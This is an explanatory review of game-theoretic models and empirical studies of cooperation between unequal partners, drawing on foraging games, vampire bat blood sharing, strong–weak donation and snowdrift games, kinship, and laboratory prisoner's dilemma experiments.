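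Unequal partners can tolerate less noise. At d = 0.5 and without noise, foragers who take equal turns need to expect more than two rounds together. They need about 2.7 rounds at η = 0.2, and they can't share at all once η reaches 0.5. If one forager has three quarters of the turns, it needs to expect more than three rounds without noise and more than six at η = 0.2, and sharing becomes impossible once η reaches 1/3.

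### Better pay does not guarantee sharing

When w lies between 2d/(1 − s + 2d) and 2d/(1 + s), mutual sharing and mutual selfishness are both equilibria. This range exists only if s is smaller than d, and it is widest for equal partners. At d = 0.5 and s = 0, it runs from w = 0.5 to 1, so neither of two equal foragers gains by being the only one to share, however long they expect to stay together. At s = 0.4 the range narrows to between 0.63 and 0.71, and at s = 0.5 it disappears.

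Mazzolini and Celani select the equilibrium with the higher payoff, which is sharing, and suggest that animals could learn the best strategies by trial and error. But they found those strategies by solving equations and did not simulate learning, so they did not show that two foragers learning separately would end up sharing.

The table gives one forager's expected food when turns are equal, d = 0.5 and w = 0.7. Each forager keeps to one plan throughout, and who goes first is random.

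| Forager's plan | Partner shares | Partner keeps more |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.67 | 0.68 |
| Keep more | 1.27 | 0.77 |

A forager that thinks its partner is as likely to share as not expects 1.17 units from sharing and 1.02 from keeping more, so it should share. If w falls to 0.55, two sharers still eat more than two selfish foragers (1.11 units each against 0.69), but the uncertain forager does slightly better by keeping more. Sharing is its better choice only when w is above about 0.59, so the case for expecting sharing is weakest in partnerships that are barely long enough to support it.

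Game theorists call the better choice under this kind of uncertainty risk-dominant. Their usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and anyone who hunts stag without help gets nothing. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) attributes the difficulty of learning to hunt stag to what a player loses when the other deviates.

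Simulated learners sometimes settle on stag and sometimes on hare. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), two players earned 4 each if both hunted stag and 2 each if both hunted hare. The less risk-averse learners settled on stag, with a combined return near 60 over the game, while the most risk-averse settled on hare, with a return near 20. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired different kinds of learner, some with human-like aversion to losses. Most, but not all, of the pairings settled on stag.

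Attitudes to risk would matter less if sharing were also the safer choice. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, in large enough populations, learning favours an equilibrium in the long run if it offers both a higher payoff and better protection against bad outcomes, whatever the players' attitudes to risk. Sharing in the forager game offers the higher payoff, but its worst result in the table, 0.68, is slightly below the worst result of keeping more. Very cautious foragers might therefore end up selfish.

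Foragers would also find it hard to learn from experience how harmful selfishness is. They discover the full harm only when their food runs out, and under the original rules a pair that runs out never eats again. They could use the lesson only with another partner, or in a version of the game that allows recovery.

People can sometimes avoid the problem by knowing what to expect of each other. Aktipis and colleagues compare the choice between osotua and loans to a stag hunt and suggest that a widely known custom lets both herders settle on the better rule.

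### Foraging more often is not the same as foraging better

In Mazzolini and Celani's game, s can stand for a difference in either task frequency or success probability, because exactly one player has the chance to bring back food each night. If both players instead go out and succeed or fail independently, then on some nights both find food and on others neither does.

A small extension of the game shows how much this matters. Suppose each forager goes out every night that it is healthy and eats its own unit when both succeed. The other rules stay the same, with d = 0.5. The table compares two such pairs with the original game.

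| Pair | Only the better or busier forager finds food | Only its partner does | Both do | Neither does | Better or busier forager shares when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goes out each night | 79% | 21% | 0 | 0 | w > 0.71 |
| Both go out, succeeding 90% and 70% of the time | 27% | 7% | 63% | 3% | w > 0.59 |
| Both go out, succeeding 30% and 10% of the time | 27% | 7% | 3% | 63% | never |

In all three pairs, the better forager finds the food on 79% of the nights when only one succeeds, so s is about 0.59 in each. Yet the pair that usually succeeds can share in a shorter partnership than the original pair, because a partner who stays healthy often feeds itself, so the better forager can eat its own find. In the pair that usually fails, both are likely to go hungry and become exhausted whatever they did the night before. A healthy partner is then worth at most about 0.07 units to the better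 forager, which gains 0.25 by keeping more. So s alone can't represent a difference in skill, because the outcome also depends on how often both partners succeed and how often both fail.

*The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (Peters and Adamou, 2022) treats skill and shared luck separately. In its model, each partner's resources are multiplied by a random factor each period, then the partners pool everything and split it equally. Fluctuations slow long-run growth. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves less than the starting amount. A lone partner's resources grow at a long-run rate of μ − σ²/2, where μ is the average growth rate and σ² measures the fluctuations. If two equal partners with independent luck pool their resources, each partner's share grows at μ − σ²/4. With μ = 0.15 and σ² = 0.2, pooling doubles the growth rate from 0.05 to 0.10.

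If the partners differ only in μ, these formulas imply that the better one gains from pooling as long as its advantage in μ is less than σ²(1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their luck. With σ² = 0.2, the advantage must be below 0.10 if their luck is independent, and below 0.05 if ρ = 0.5. If they always have good and bad periods together, the better partner gains nothing from pooling. The original forager game is at the opposite extreme, because whenever one partner succeeds, the other brings back nothing. However, partners in Peters and Adamou's model cannot break the agreement, whereas a forager can keep the larger portion on its turn.

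### Sharing without keeping track

Memory-based reciprocity fails in the forager game because cost equals benefit. Mazzolini and Celani add that the other four explanations for cooperation on the biologist Martin Nowak's list fail for the same reason. Their foragers need no memory, only the ability to recognise a partner's health, and even that is unnecessary in the version Mazzolini and Celani solve. There, the next meal alone determines the partner's health, so a healthy forager faces the same choice whether its partner is currently healthy or exhausted. Seeing the partner's condition would matter if health carried over from one night to the next.

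Osotua also works without a record of past gifts, but it requires partners to be honest about their needs. A herder can cheat by asking without need or refusing when able to give. Aktipis and colleagues think cattle make this difficult because everyone can see them. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders, the number of animals in a herd correlated at 0.98 with the number its keeper owned. Even so, osotua reliably did better than no exchange only when herders who could give did so at least 80% of the time.

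Some animals take both need and past behaviour into account. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, let 14 rats pull food towards a partner who had either helped or refused to help. The rats gave more to partners who had helped, and when pulling became harder they cut back on help to those who had refused. How much a rat helped also depended on the benefit to the recipient. A forager in Mazzolini and Celani's game would treat partners who had helped and partners who had refused alike.

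In Barclay's model, the value of secretly keeping a partner available is proportional to 1 − f, where f is the chance of finding a substitute, so it falls as f rises. But a higher f usually makes help more worthwhile when others can see it, because they may be future partners.

Taking turns creates a further difficulty for partners who rely on memory. When players act at the same time, both can respond to the same last round, but when they alternate, each looks back on a different pair of moves. Park and colleagues found almost no difference in cooperation between the two arrangements when nobody made mistakes, but alternating players cooperated less when 2% of moves were mistakes. In simultaneous games, players can keep cooperation going by repeating a move that gave a good result and switching otherwise. In alternating games with mistakes, no fixed rule based only on each player's last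 move can do this, so players must sometimes choose at random.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that when players' behaviour also changed their environment, taking turns usually reduced cooperation, even without mistakes. The exception was when a defection on the latest move always made the environment poor and cooperation after a defection had at most a moderate chance of making it rich again. Defectors then did lasting harm that their partners could not easily undo. Sun and colleagues modelled strict alternation and left irregular turns for later work, such as when a vampire bat finds blood several nights in a row while its partner fails. In the forager game, such runs become more common as s rises.

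## Vampire bats: does rank or foraging failure distort food sharing?

Common vampire bats, which inspired the forager game, share food with relatives and non-relatives. They drink only blood, and when a bat returns to the roost hungry, a roost-mate may regurgitate part of its own meal for it. Two kinds of inequality could distort this exchange. Some bats fail to feed far more often than others, and some may be able to push others away from food.

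### Why bats share blood

A hunting vampire bat gets either a large meal or nothing. A post on a bat research website, *foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015), describes a male that was still 6 g heavier three or four hours after a researcher first caught it, despite urinating the whole time. Vampire bats can't store the surplus as fat. According to *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus* (Denault and McFarlane, 1995), they can starve after as little as 48–72 hours without food, so two failed nights in a row may be fatal.

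A small amount of blood therefore matters a great deal to a bat close to starving and very little to a full one. Whitlock and colleagues point out that this meets a condition for reciprocity, that the recipient gains more than the donor loses.

About 8% of adults fail to feed on a given night, according to Wilkinson's *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984), which Denault and McFarlane cite. The website post gives failure rates of 7% among 340 adults and 33% among 258 bats under two years old, a nearly fivefold difference. Pooling the two groups gives the 18% that Mazzolini and Celani quote for bats in general. *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior* describes hunting as a set of complex skills that bats learn gradually, and food from others matters most while they are young.

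An adult and a young bat are therefore very unequal partners. If their failures to feed are independent, only the adult feeds on about 31% of nights and only the young bat on about 5%, so the adult has six to seven chances to give for every chance to receive. It gains on balance only if receiving a donation when hungry helps it six or seven times as much as giving one when fed harms it. The inequality does not last, though. Vampire bats can live at least 17 years in the wild, so an adult that feeds a young non-relative may later have a competent partner for years.

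### Who feeds whom in the wild

*The social organization of the common vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1985) describes three groups of 8 to 12 adult females that roosted in hollow trees in Costa Rica. Wilkinson and his assistants saw 110 regurgitations in more than 400 hours of watching, and in 77 of them mothers fed their nursing young. This giving between the most unequal partners was thus mostly one-sided, and kinship can explain it without repayment.

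The remaining 33 donations were between other bats, some related and some not. Among bats over eight months old, Wilkinson found no sign that age, sex or a female's reproductive condition affected how often a bat gave blood. Young bats fail to feed so often that they should have less to give, but 33 donations are too few to reveal any but a large difference.

Time spent together mattered more. In 28 of the 33 cases, Wilkinson could identify every bat in the roost old enough to be a donor. In 21 of those, donor and recipient roosted together more than was typical for their group. Some partnerships lasted many years, which gives partners a long time to reciprocate. Two females that another researcher had banded in 1970 were still close roost-mates 12 years later.

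Wilkinson (1984) found that relatedness and the opportunity to reciprocate had independent and equal effects on sharing. Unrelated bats also exchanged blood in captivity.

### The fasting experiments

In captivity, researchers can choose which bat goes hungry. They remove one bat from the colony, keep it without food for a day, put it back and record which bats feed it. Carter and Wilkinson, in *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), did this with 20 bats over two years. The bats were equally familiar with each other, but only some were related.

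Carter and Wilkinson tested whether vampire bats feed non-relatives only because they mistake them for kin, give to anyone in the group, or give in to harassment by hungry roost-mates. They found that past sharing and grooming predicted donations better than relatedness or harassment did. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats had ignored kinship. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015) reports that the best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it received from that bat.

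*Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* mainly describes a further experiment, in which researchers fasted 14 adult females on six occasions and measured donations from 28 possible donors. For part of the time, they prevented a female's past donors from helping her by fasting or removing them. *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates* (2015) reports that females that had fed non-relatives received more food from non-relatives when they needed it. A bat with several partners can therefore cope with losing one, unlike a player in the forager game.

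These experiments show that giving and receiving go together, but not whether bats withhold help from a partner that stops giving, as Leimar and McNamara's strict definition of reciprocity requires. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, think vampire bats help partners they have come to like. Such attachments build up over many encounters, so help evens out over time and a bat need not match each favour. Such a bat might keep feeding an unlucky partner through a long run of failures.

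The method also removes the inequality that age creates in the wild. Researchers decide which bats miss a meal and fast different bats in turn, so most bats get chances both to give and to receive.

### Rank at the feeder

Crisp, Brent and Carter (2021), in *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats*, asked whether rank makes sharing one-sided. They filmed a captive colony of 24 adult females and nine young in Panama for 70 nights. The bats drank from a row of blood spouts. A bat won a contest if it displaced another from a spout, held its place when another approached, or kept the other waiting. The researchers could identify both bats in 1,023 contests.

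Each bat was ranked by a score based on its wins and losses, with more credit for beating successful opponents. The females had a shallow hierarchy. Its steepness, which measures how much scores differ from one rank to the next, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Winners were predictable only when two bats were far apart in rank. On three other measures of how orderly a hierarchy is, the colony was in the lowest 6% of 172 datasets from 84 species. Neither heavier females nor mothers ranked detectably higher.

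Crisp and colleagues then compared rank with grooming and food sharing in fasting trials on the same colony. The table gives their results for the 24 adult females. The first and third rows are correlations, and the second is the effect of a difference in rank after allowing for help received.

| Question | Grooming | Food sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Did higher-ranking females give more? | 0.15 (p = 0.5) | −0.04 (p = 0.9) |
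| Did females give more to those above or below them? | −0.05 (p = 0.3) | 0.07 (p = 0.4) |
| Did the balance between giving and receiving depend on the gap in rank? | −0.09 (p = 0.9) | 0.03 (p = 0.4) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from chance. The third row is the most direct test of exploitation, because it relates the difference in two bats' ranks to how evenly they helped each other. One analysis suggested that females fed partners of more distant rank, whether higher or lower, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers measured rank differently or corrected for the number of tests.

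The study provides little evidence about how a steep hierarchy would affect food sharing. In some primates with steep hierarchies, low-ranking individuals direct their grooming toward higher-ranking ones, but in this colony even the top and bottom females were not very different in dominance. The bats' ranks were also uncertain because the researchers saw many pairs compete only a few times or never, which makes a real effect of rank harder to detect.

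Unlimited food is a more serious problem because it kept rank from affecting which bats went hungry or how many nights a bat had blood to share. The spouts stayed open all night, so a bat that lost a contest could drink from another spout or wait. The study therefore tested whether dominant females received more help or gave less in return, but it didn't test what happens when dominance makes one partner the main provider.

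Tolerance could also have hidden the hierarchy. If a dominant female let her grooming partners feed beside her or even take her place, the researchers would have recorded some of those favours as defeats. Crisp and colleagues think their study's limitations would make the hierarchy look weaker than it is, and they suggest making pairs of bats compete for limited food.

Male vampire bats have clearer dominance relationships than females, but studying them wouldn't easily show whether rank affects food sharing. Males share much less food than females do, and any difference between the sexes could have causes other than rank.

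Crisp and colleagues suggest that females are so egalitarian because they cooperate with roost-mates but compete for food mainly with bats from elsewhere. Wilkinson's radio tracking fits this idea, since females that often roosted together were no more likely than others to hunt in the same places.

For *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, Ripperger and Carter (2021) put proximity sensors on 50 wild female vampire bats. Closely bonded females left the roost separately but often met again far away from it. Pairs that had groomed and fed each other more in captivity met more often. But half of the encounters lasted no more than a second, so they don't show that partners regularly compete over the same wound.

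### First encounters and later roles

Even without a steep hierarchy, a brief early contest between two bats might have lasting effects if it settled who gives and who takes. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* (Carter, Ripperger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether first encounters predict how much bats later help each other.

In their first study, the researchers introduced female vampire bats from distant sites to each other in small cages and filmed the first six hours. Thirty of the 35 pairs sniffed or licked each other, and only three had an aggressive encounter. Among the 26 pairs with later records, neither friendly nor aggressive behaviour clearly predicted how much the bats groomed or fed each other over the next ten months.

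The second study used proximity sensors to record how long 20 females spent near each other on their first day together in a larger cage. Time together in the first four hours best predicted later grooming, and a pair one standard deviation above average groomed 32% more. When the researchers counted the first 16 hours, the difference shrank to 8%. Across all analyses, first contact explained only about 0.6–3% of the variation in later grooming.

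Caging bats together later had a much larger effect. In the seventh week, the researchers put randomly chosen trios of bats from different sites together in small cages for a week. Grooming between these cage-mates rose by 238% and stayed higher after they returned to the main group.

These results make it unlikely that a first meeting fixes the strength of a relationship. They are weaker evidence about roles, because Carter and colleagues predicted how much bats helped each other and did not test whether one partner became the main giver. With only three aggressive pairs, they also had little chance of detecting the effects of early bullying. Other work suggests that new partners groom each other before they share food, which would let a bat learn something about a partner before risking a meal on it.

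### Keeping one bat in the roost

Mazzolini and Celani proposed testing their model directly by keeping one bat in the roost so that its partner does more of the hunting. Researchers would then see whether the amount of blood passing between the two changed and whether one began to exploit the other. Mazzolini and Celani also suggested varying the food supply to see whether scarcity or abundance reduces sharing.

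The fasting experiments already include the basic step, because a fasted bat has in effect lost its turn. The proposed test would require the same bat to lose its turn repeatedly. The 2015 experiment came closer because it stopped particular donors from giving, but it was designed to test whether a hungry female could get food from others. The proposed test would examine whether successful bats stop feeding a partner that can't repay them.

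If two bats expect to be together for a year of nights, and a selfish bat keeps three quarters of the food, the forager game predicts that they will share equally until one of them does more than 99.8% of the hunting. Keeping a bat in on three nights out of four should therefore make no difference. If sharing continued, the result would fit the game, but it would equally fit Schweinfurth and Call's view that bats feed partners they like. The two explanations differ clearly only when one bat almost never hunts. The game predicts that its partner will then stop sharing equally, while a strong bond might lead the partner to keep feeding it.

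Confinement could also affect the relationship directly. A bat kept in the roost may spend more time with its roost-mates, and a week of forced proximity increased grooming in the 2024 study. Researchers could control for this by keeping a second group of bats in the roost and feeding them full meals, so that they have the same company but still have blood to share.

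## Repeated cooperation between a strong and a weak partner

Two bats or two foragers are unequal partners when one finds food more often than the other. In a 2025 model by Colnaghi and colleagues, the partners act equally often, but the strong player provides more help than the weak player can return. The strong player therefore gains less from cooperation and has more reason to stop.

### Why the strong player stops first

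The model is a repeated donation game. In each round, each player decides whether to help the other, which reduces the helper's own payoff by c. The strong player's help is worth (1 + k)b and the weak player's is worth (1 − k)b, where k is the power gap, from 0 for equal players to just below 1. If both cooperate, the strong player gains (1 − k)b − c and the weak player gains (1 + k)b − c. The total is 2b − 2c for any k, so a wider gap shifts gains from the strong player to the weak one.

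The strong player takes less here despite its power. It is powerful because the weak partner loses a great deal if the strong player stops helping, while the strong player loses little if the weak partner stops.

Each player either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. As in any donation game, w must exceed a player's cost divided by the benefit its partner gives. For the strong player, this means

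**w > c/((1 − k)b)**

The weak player's threshold, c/((1 + k)b), is lower than the strong player's whenever the players are unequal. The table shows the gap between the two thresholds when b = 1 and c = 0.4.

| Power gap k | Strong player's gain per round | Weak player's gain per round | Strong player needs w above | Weak player needs w above | Rounds the pair must expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
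| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 | never | 0.25 | no number is enough |

At k = 0.6, the weak player's help is worth 0.4, exactly what the strong player gives up by helping in return. If k is higher than 0.6, the strong player would lose by cooperating, however long the partnership lasted.

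These results depend on the assumption that both players pay the same cost. If larger gifts cost more, so that the strong player pays (1 + k)c, its threshold at k = 0.25 rises from 0.53 to 0.67, and full cooperation becomes impossible at about k = 0.43. But strength may also make helping easier. If the strong player pays only (1 − k)c and the weak player pays (1 + k)c, both thresholds stay at c/b regardless of the power gap.

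Even at k = 0.6, both players could benefit from a less demanding arrangement. If the weak player helped in every round and the strong player in two rounds out of five, each would gain an average of 0.24 per round compared with no cooperation. The threat of ending cooperation could therefore sustain this arrangement if the partnership lasted long enough. Colnaghi and colleagues' model rules this out because its players can only reciprocate move for move or refuse altogether.

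### How reciprocity spreads when roles are fixed

A cooperating pair may be stable even though cooperation would have trouble getting started. To study how it spreads, Colnaghi and colleagues consider one group of strong individuals and one of weak individuals, whose members meet across the divide. Let x be the fraction of strong individuals who reciprocate and y the fraction of weak ones. A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the alternative, so the fractions change at these rates:

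- Strong: x(1 − x){[w/(1 − w)][(1 − k)b − c]y − c}
- Weak: y(1 − y){[w/(1 − w)][(1 + k)b − c]x − c}

The terms in curly brackets compare reciprocating with defecting. A reciprocator loses c in the first round, whoever the partner is. It recovers this loss in later rounds, but only if the partner also reciprocates.

Mutual defection is always stable. Mutual reciprocity is also stable when w is above the strong player's threshold. A population in which one group helps and the other never does is not stable, because the helpers would do better to stop.

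These equations also give the fraction of reciprocators that each group needs among its partners for reciprocating to be worthwhile. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and w = 0.9, the fraction is about 7% for equal players. At k = 0.5, strong players need at least 44% of weak players to reciprocate, while weak players need only 4% of strong players to. The ten rounds expected at w = 0.9 are twice as many as an unequal pair needs to stay cooperative, but strong players in a population of mostly defectors would still have little reason to begin.

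### When anyone can be strong or weak

Colnaghi and colleagues cite evidence that people's sense of their own power varies more with the situation than from person to person. In another version of their model, each individual is equally likely to be strong or weak when it meets a partner, and keeps that role for the whole encounter. Half of its encounters are with equals, a quarter with stronger partners and a quarter with weaker ones. It can reciprocate or always defect in each of these three situations, which gives eight strategies.

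Changing roles between encounters does not lower the threshold. If w is too low, the strong player still does best to defect, even if it gained as the weak player last time, because its current partner responds only to what happens in this encounter. In the income-sharing model of Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, by contrast, the same two people could swap roles.

Four of the eight strategies can be stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They are the ones that make the same choice in both unequal roles:

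- Reciprocate with everyone
- Defect against everyone
- Reciprocate only with equals
- Reciprocate only with unequal partners

A strategy of reciprocating when weak and defecting when strong does badly against itself, because the weak player pays c and gets nothing back.

Colnaghi and colleagues then calculated which strategies would be common in a population of 500 at k = 0.5. In their model, individuals reproduce one at a time, more successful individuals are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. New strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Defecting against everyone was most common when w was low, and reciprocating with everyone was most common when w was high. Reciprocating only with equals was most common in a narrow range of w, and only in larger populations, while reciprocating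 only with unequal partners was never the most common strategy. The ability to recognise who is stronger therefore brings almost no advantage in this game.

### The snowdrift game: one contributor is enough

Being able to recognise power helps more when one player can do the job for both. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes the usual version of the snowdrift game, in which either of two stranded people would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

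In Colnaghi and colleagues' version, clearing the road costs 2c in total, which the players split if both shovel. As before, the strong player gets (1 − k)b from the result and the weak player gets (1 + k)b. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the payoffs for one round are:

| | Weak player shovels | Weak player waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player shovels** | Strong 0.1, weak 1.1 | Strong −0.3, weak 1.5 |
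| **Strong player waits** | Strong 0.5, weak 0.7 | Both 0 |

Here only the weak player would shovel alone, so the strong player can wait for it to do the work.

Repeating the game can still lead both players to shovel, again if w > c/((1 − k)b), which means w > 0.8 in this example. When w is between 0.4 and 0.8, only equals can sustain reciprocity. In that range, a population can settle on reciprocating with equals and stronger partners while defecting against weaker ones. The table compares this strategy with the four that can be stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

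| With equals | When weaker | When stronger | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | Reciprocate | Reciprocate | Stable at high w, and common there | Stable at high w, and common there |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | Always stable, and common at low w | Not stable |
| Reciprocate | Defect | Defect | Can be stable, but rarely does best | Not stable |
| Defect | Reciprocate | Reciprocate | Can be stable, but never does best | Not stable |
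| Reciprocate | Reciprocate | Defect | Not stable | Can be stable, and does best at low w |

The last strategy produces one-sided giving, but the giver isn't necessarily worse off than its partner. In the example, the weak player does all the work and still has a net gain of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the strong player.

The arrangement also lasts only one round. A weak player using tit-for-tat shovels in the first round, sees that its partner did nothing and then refuses too, so neither shovels again in that encounter. At w = 0.6, an unequal pair gains 1.2 units in total, while a pair that cooperated throughout would expect 3. Colnaghi and colleagues present the strategy as a way to maximise joint payoffs by having the players make opposite choices. One shoveller is better than none but produces no more joint gain in a round than two, and lasting cooperation yields more in total. This helps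 explain why reciprocating with everyone takes over as w rises.

People seem to settle on a similar division of labour in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which a group needs only one volunteer. Members of equal groups often take turns, while in unequal groups the member with the lowest cost volunteers most of the time. Diekmann and Przepiorka, in *Take one for the team!*, explain this pattern as a norm that can emerge without anyone stating it. Colnaghi and colleagues' players, however, differ in what they gain rather than in their costs.

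In both of Colnaghi and colleagues' games, the average frequency of cooperation falls as k rises, most steeply when w is high. Their players make no mistakes, and the only basic strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection. They justify this choice by arguing that if tit-for-tat can't replace defection under these conditions, no other cooperative strategy can. This argument supports their results about how cooperation starts more than those about the forms it might later take.

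### Unequal relatives

Kinship can also lead to one-sided giving, but here the strong player gives. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens when relatedness, r, lies between the two players' cost-to-benefit ratios, cᵢ/bᵢ. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and k = 0.5, this ratio is 0.27 for the strong player and 0.8 for the weak player.

If r is below both ratios, the players still need to reciprocate, but kinship makes this easier. Player i, whose partner is player j, cooperates when

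w > (cᵢ − rbᵢ)/(bⱼ − rcⱼ).

Applying this to the strong and weak players gives the following results:

| Relationship | r | Most cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | Both cooperate if w > 0.80 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | Both cooperate if w > 0.47 |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | Both cooperate if w > 0.20 |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | The strong player always helps and the weak player never does |

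Full siblings cannot sustain reciprocity because the strong one's threat to stop helping is not credible. The strong sibling keeps helping even when the weak one does not, so it loses 0.4 per round and the weak one gains 1.5. If two half-siblings cooperated, the strong one would gain 0.1 per round and the weak one 1.1. Both siblings would help regardless of what the other did only if their relatedness were above 0.8.

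Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of 200 islands with ten individuals each. Individuals met in pairs, and one partner gave up half as much as the other when it helped. The fewer offspring left an island, the more closely related its inhabitants became. Without mutation, the frequency of cooperation fell from about 0.7 to 0.2 as relatedness rose from 0 to 0.2, then rose slowly to 0.5 as relatedness approached 1.

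This fits the prediction that moderate kinship can undermine reciprocity. It does not confirm the prediction that both players help when relatedness is high, since the payoffs in the simulations should have produced full cooperation above r = 1/3. One reason for the difference is that relatives on the same island also compete to leave offspring there, so helping a relative does less to spread the helper's genes. The simple rule for single encounters ignores this effect.

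### Unequal pay in the laboratory

When people play the prisoner's dilemma for unequal amounts of money, they often cooperate less. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007) had 54 students at the University of Bonn each play 40 rounds with the same partner. All the students knew both players' payoffs and when the game would end.

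A higher-paid player got 18 points for defecting on a cooperator, 12 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A lower-paid player got two thirds of each amount. Nine pairs had two higher-paid players, nine had two lower-paid players and nine had one of each.

| Pair | Choices to cooperate | Rounds in which both cooperated | Mutual cooperation that continued into the next round | Pairs that both cooperated for more than 20 rounds in a row |
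|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lower-paid players | 70% | 65% | 96% | 7 of 9 |
| Two higher-paid players | 59% | 48% | 85% | 4 of 9 |
| One of each | 39% | 22% | 86% | 1 of 9 |

Cooperation in the unequal pairs fell to 15% during the first ten rounds and then rose slowly to about 55% by round 33. These pairs had particular trouble reaching mutual cooperation, but once they did, they sustained it from one round to the next about as often as pairs of higher-paid players.

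The evidence is modest because each group had only nine pairs. Unequal pairs cooperated significantly less than the two kinds of equal pair combined (p ≤ 0.047 in a one-sided test), but the difference was less clear when they were compared with the higher-paid pairs alone.

When one player broke off mutual cooperation, it was usually the lower-paid one. After a round of mutual cooperation, lower-paid players defected alone nine times and higher-paid players twice. After mutual defection, higher-paid players tried cooperating again 28 times, compared with 11 for lower-paid players. These moves came from only a few pairs, so they show a tendency at most. Over the whole game, the two types cooperated at similar rates, 41% for the higher-paid and 37% for the lower-paid.

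Colnaghi and colleagues think these results agree with their model. The lower-paid player corresponds to their strong player, because both gain less than their partners from mutual cooperation and are more inclined to defect. But their threshold can't explain the drop in cooperation, because it is 1/2 for both types here and doesn't change when all of one player's payoffs are scaled.

Comparison with the partner's pay is a better explanation. Beckenkamp and colleagues suggest that higher-paid players saw mutual cooperation as the obvious goal, while lower-paid players felt entitled to defect occasionally to even out the pay. This disagreement between players matches the distinction in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* between proportional fairness, which would allow payoffs of 12 and 8, and equality.

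The players could have earned equal scores with little loss. If the higher-earning player had always cooperated and the lower-earning one had defected in every fourth round, both would have averaged nine points. No pair found this pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds and averaged nine and six points, less for each than they would have earned by cooperating steadily. Players in the Bonn experiment couldn't talk to each other. Beckenkamp and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with related games, communication made such patterns easier to establish.

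Two experiments multiplied one player's payoffs without changing that player's incentives. Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs and found 31% cooperation, compared with 39% between equals. In the unequal pairs, lower-paid players cooperated in 25% of rounds and higher-paid players in 37%. Talley (1974) varied whether players knew each other's payoffs. Full information increased cooperation between equals but reduced it between unequal players, mainly because the lower-paid ones cooperated less. Their own payoffs were the same with or without the information, which supports the idea that they were reacting to how their payoffs compared with their partners'.

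Not every study found an effect. The second of Schellenberg's two series of experiments in 1964 showed no significant difference between equal and unequal games. In a 1999 experiment, Croson found 78% cooperation between equal players and 63% between unequal players, but no significant difference between the higher-paid and lower-paid players.

These experiments test how people respond to unequal pay rather than whether the strong player's threshold is correct. A direct test of Colnaghi and colleagues' formula would need payoffs that change T − R relative to T − P for one player, and a game whose last round the players couldn't predict. Colnaghi and colleagues also suggest testing whether strong players defect more in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

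### Unequal power to punish

A player can also be powerful because it can do more harm. Bone, Wallace, Bshary and Raihani studied this kind of power in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, using 120 students at University College London. Each student played 50 rounds with a partner of equal power and 50 with a partner of unequal power, without knowing when either game would end.

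In each round, both players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. The interaction ended at the shorter of the two times, and both players earned one unit for each second it lasted. The player who chose the shorter time also got a six-unit bonus, which the players split if they chose the same time. Each player could then give up one unit to punish the other. The target lost one unit if the punisher was weak and six if the punisher was strong.

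*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* reports the earlier version of the experiment. It also had 120 participants, but they could only cooperate or defect, and a strong player's punishment cost the target four units. The table gives the results of both versions.

| Player and partner | Median time chosen, out of 5 seconds | Rounds with cooperation in the earlier experiment |
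|---|---|---|
| Weak with weak | 2.51 | 70% |
| Weak with strong | 3.32 | 77% |
| Strong with weak | 3.24 | 78% |
| Strong with strong | 3.85 | 84% |

Unequal pairs cooperated more than pairs of weak players and less than pairs of strong ones. In the earlier experiment, their average was about 77%, almost exactly the average for the two kinds of equal pair.

Strong players used their power to punish. When a partner had chosen a shorter time, they punished weak partners in 41% of cases and strong partners in 30%. Weak players punished weak partners in 19% of cases and strong partners in 14%. But punishment did not make the target more likely to cooperate for longer in the next round, and it often led the target to retaliate.

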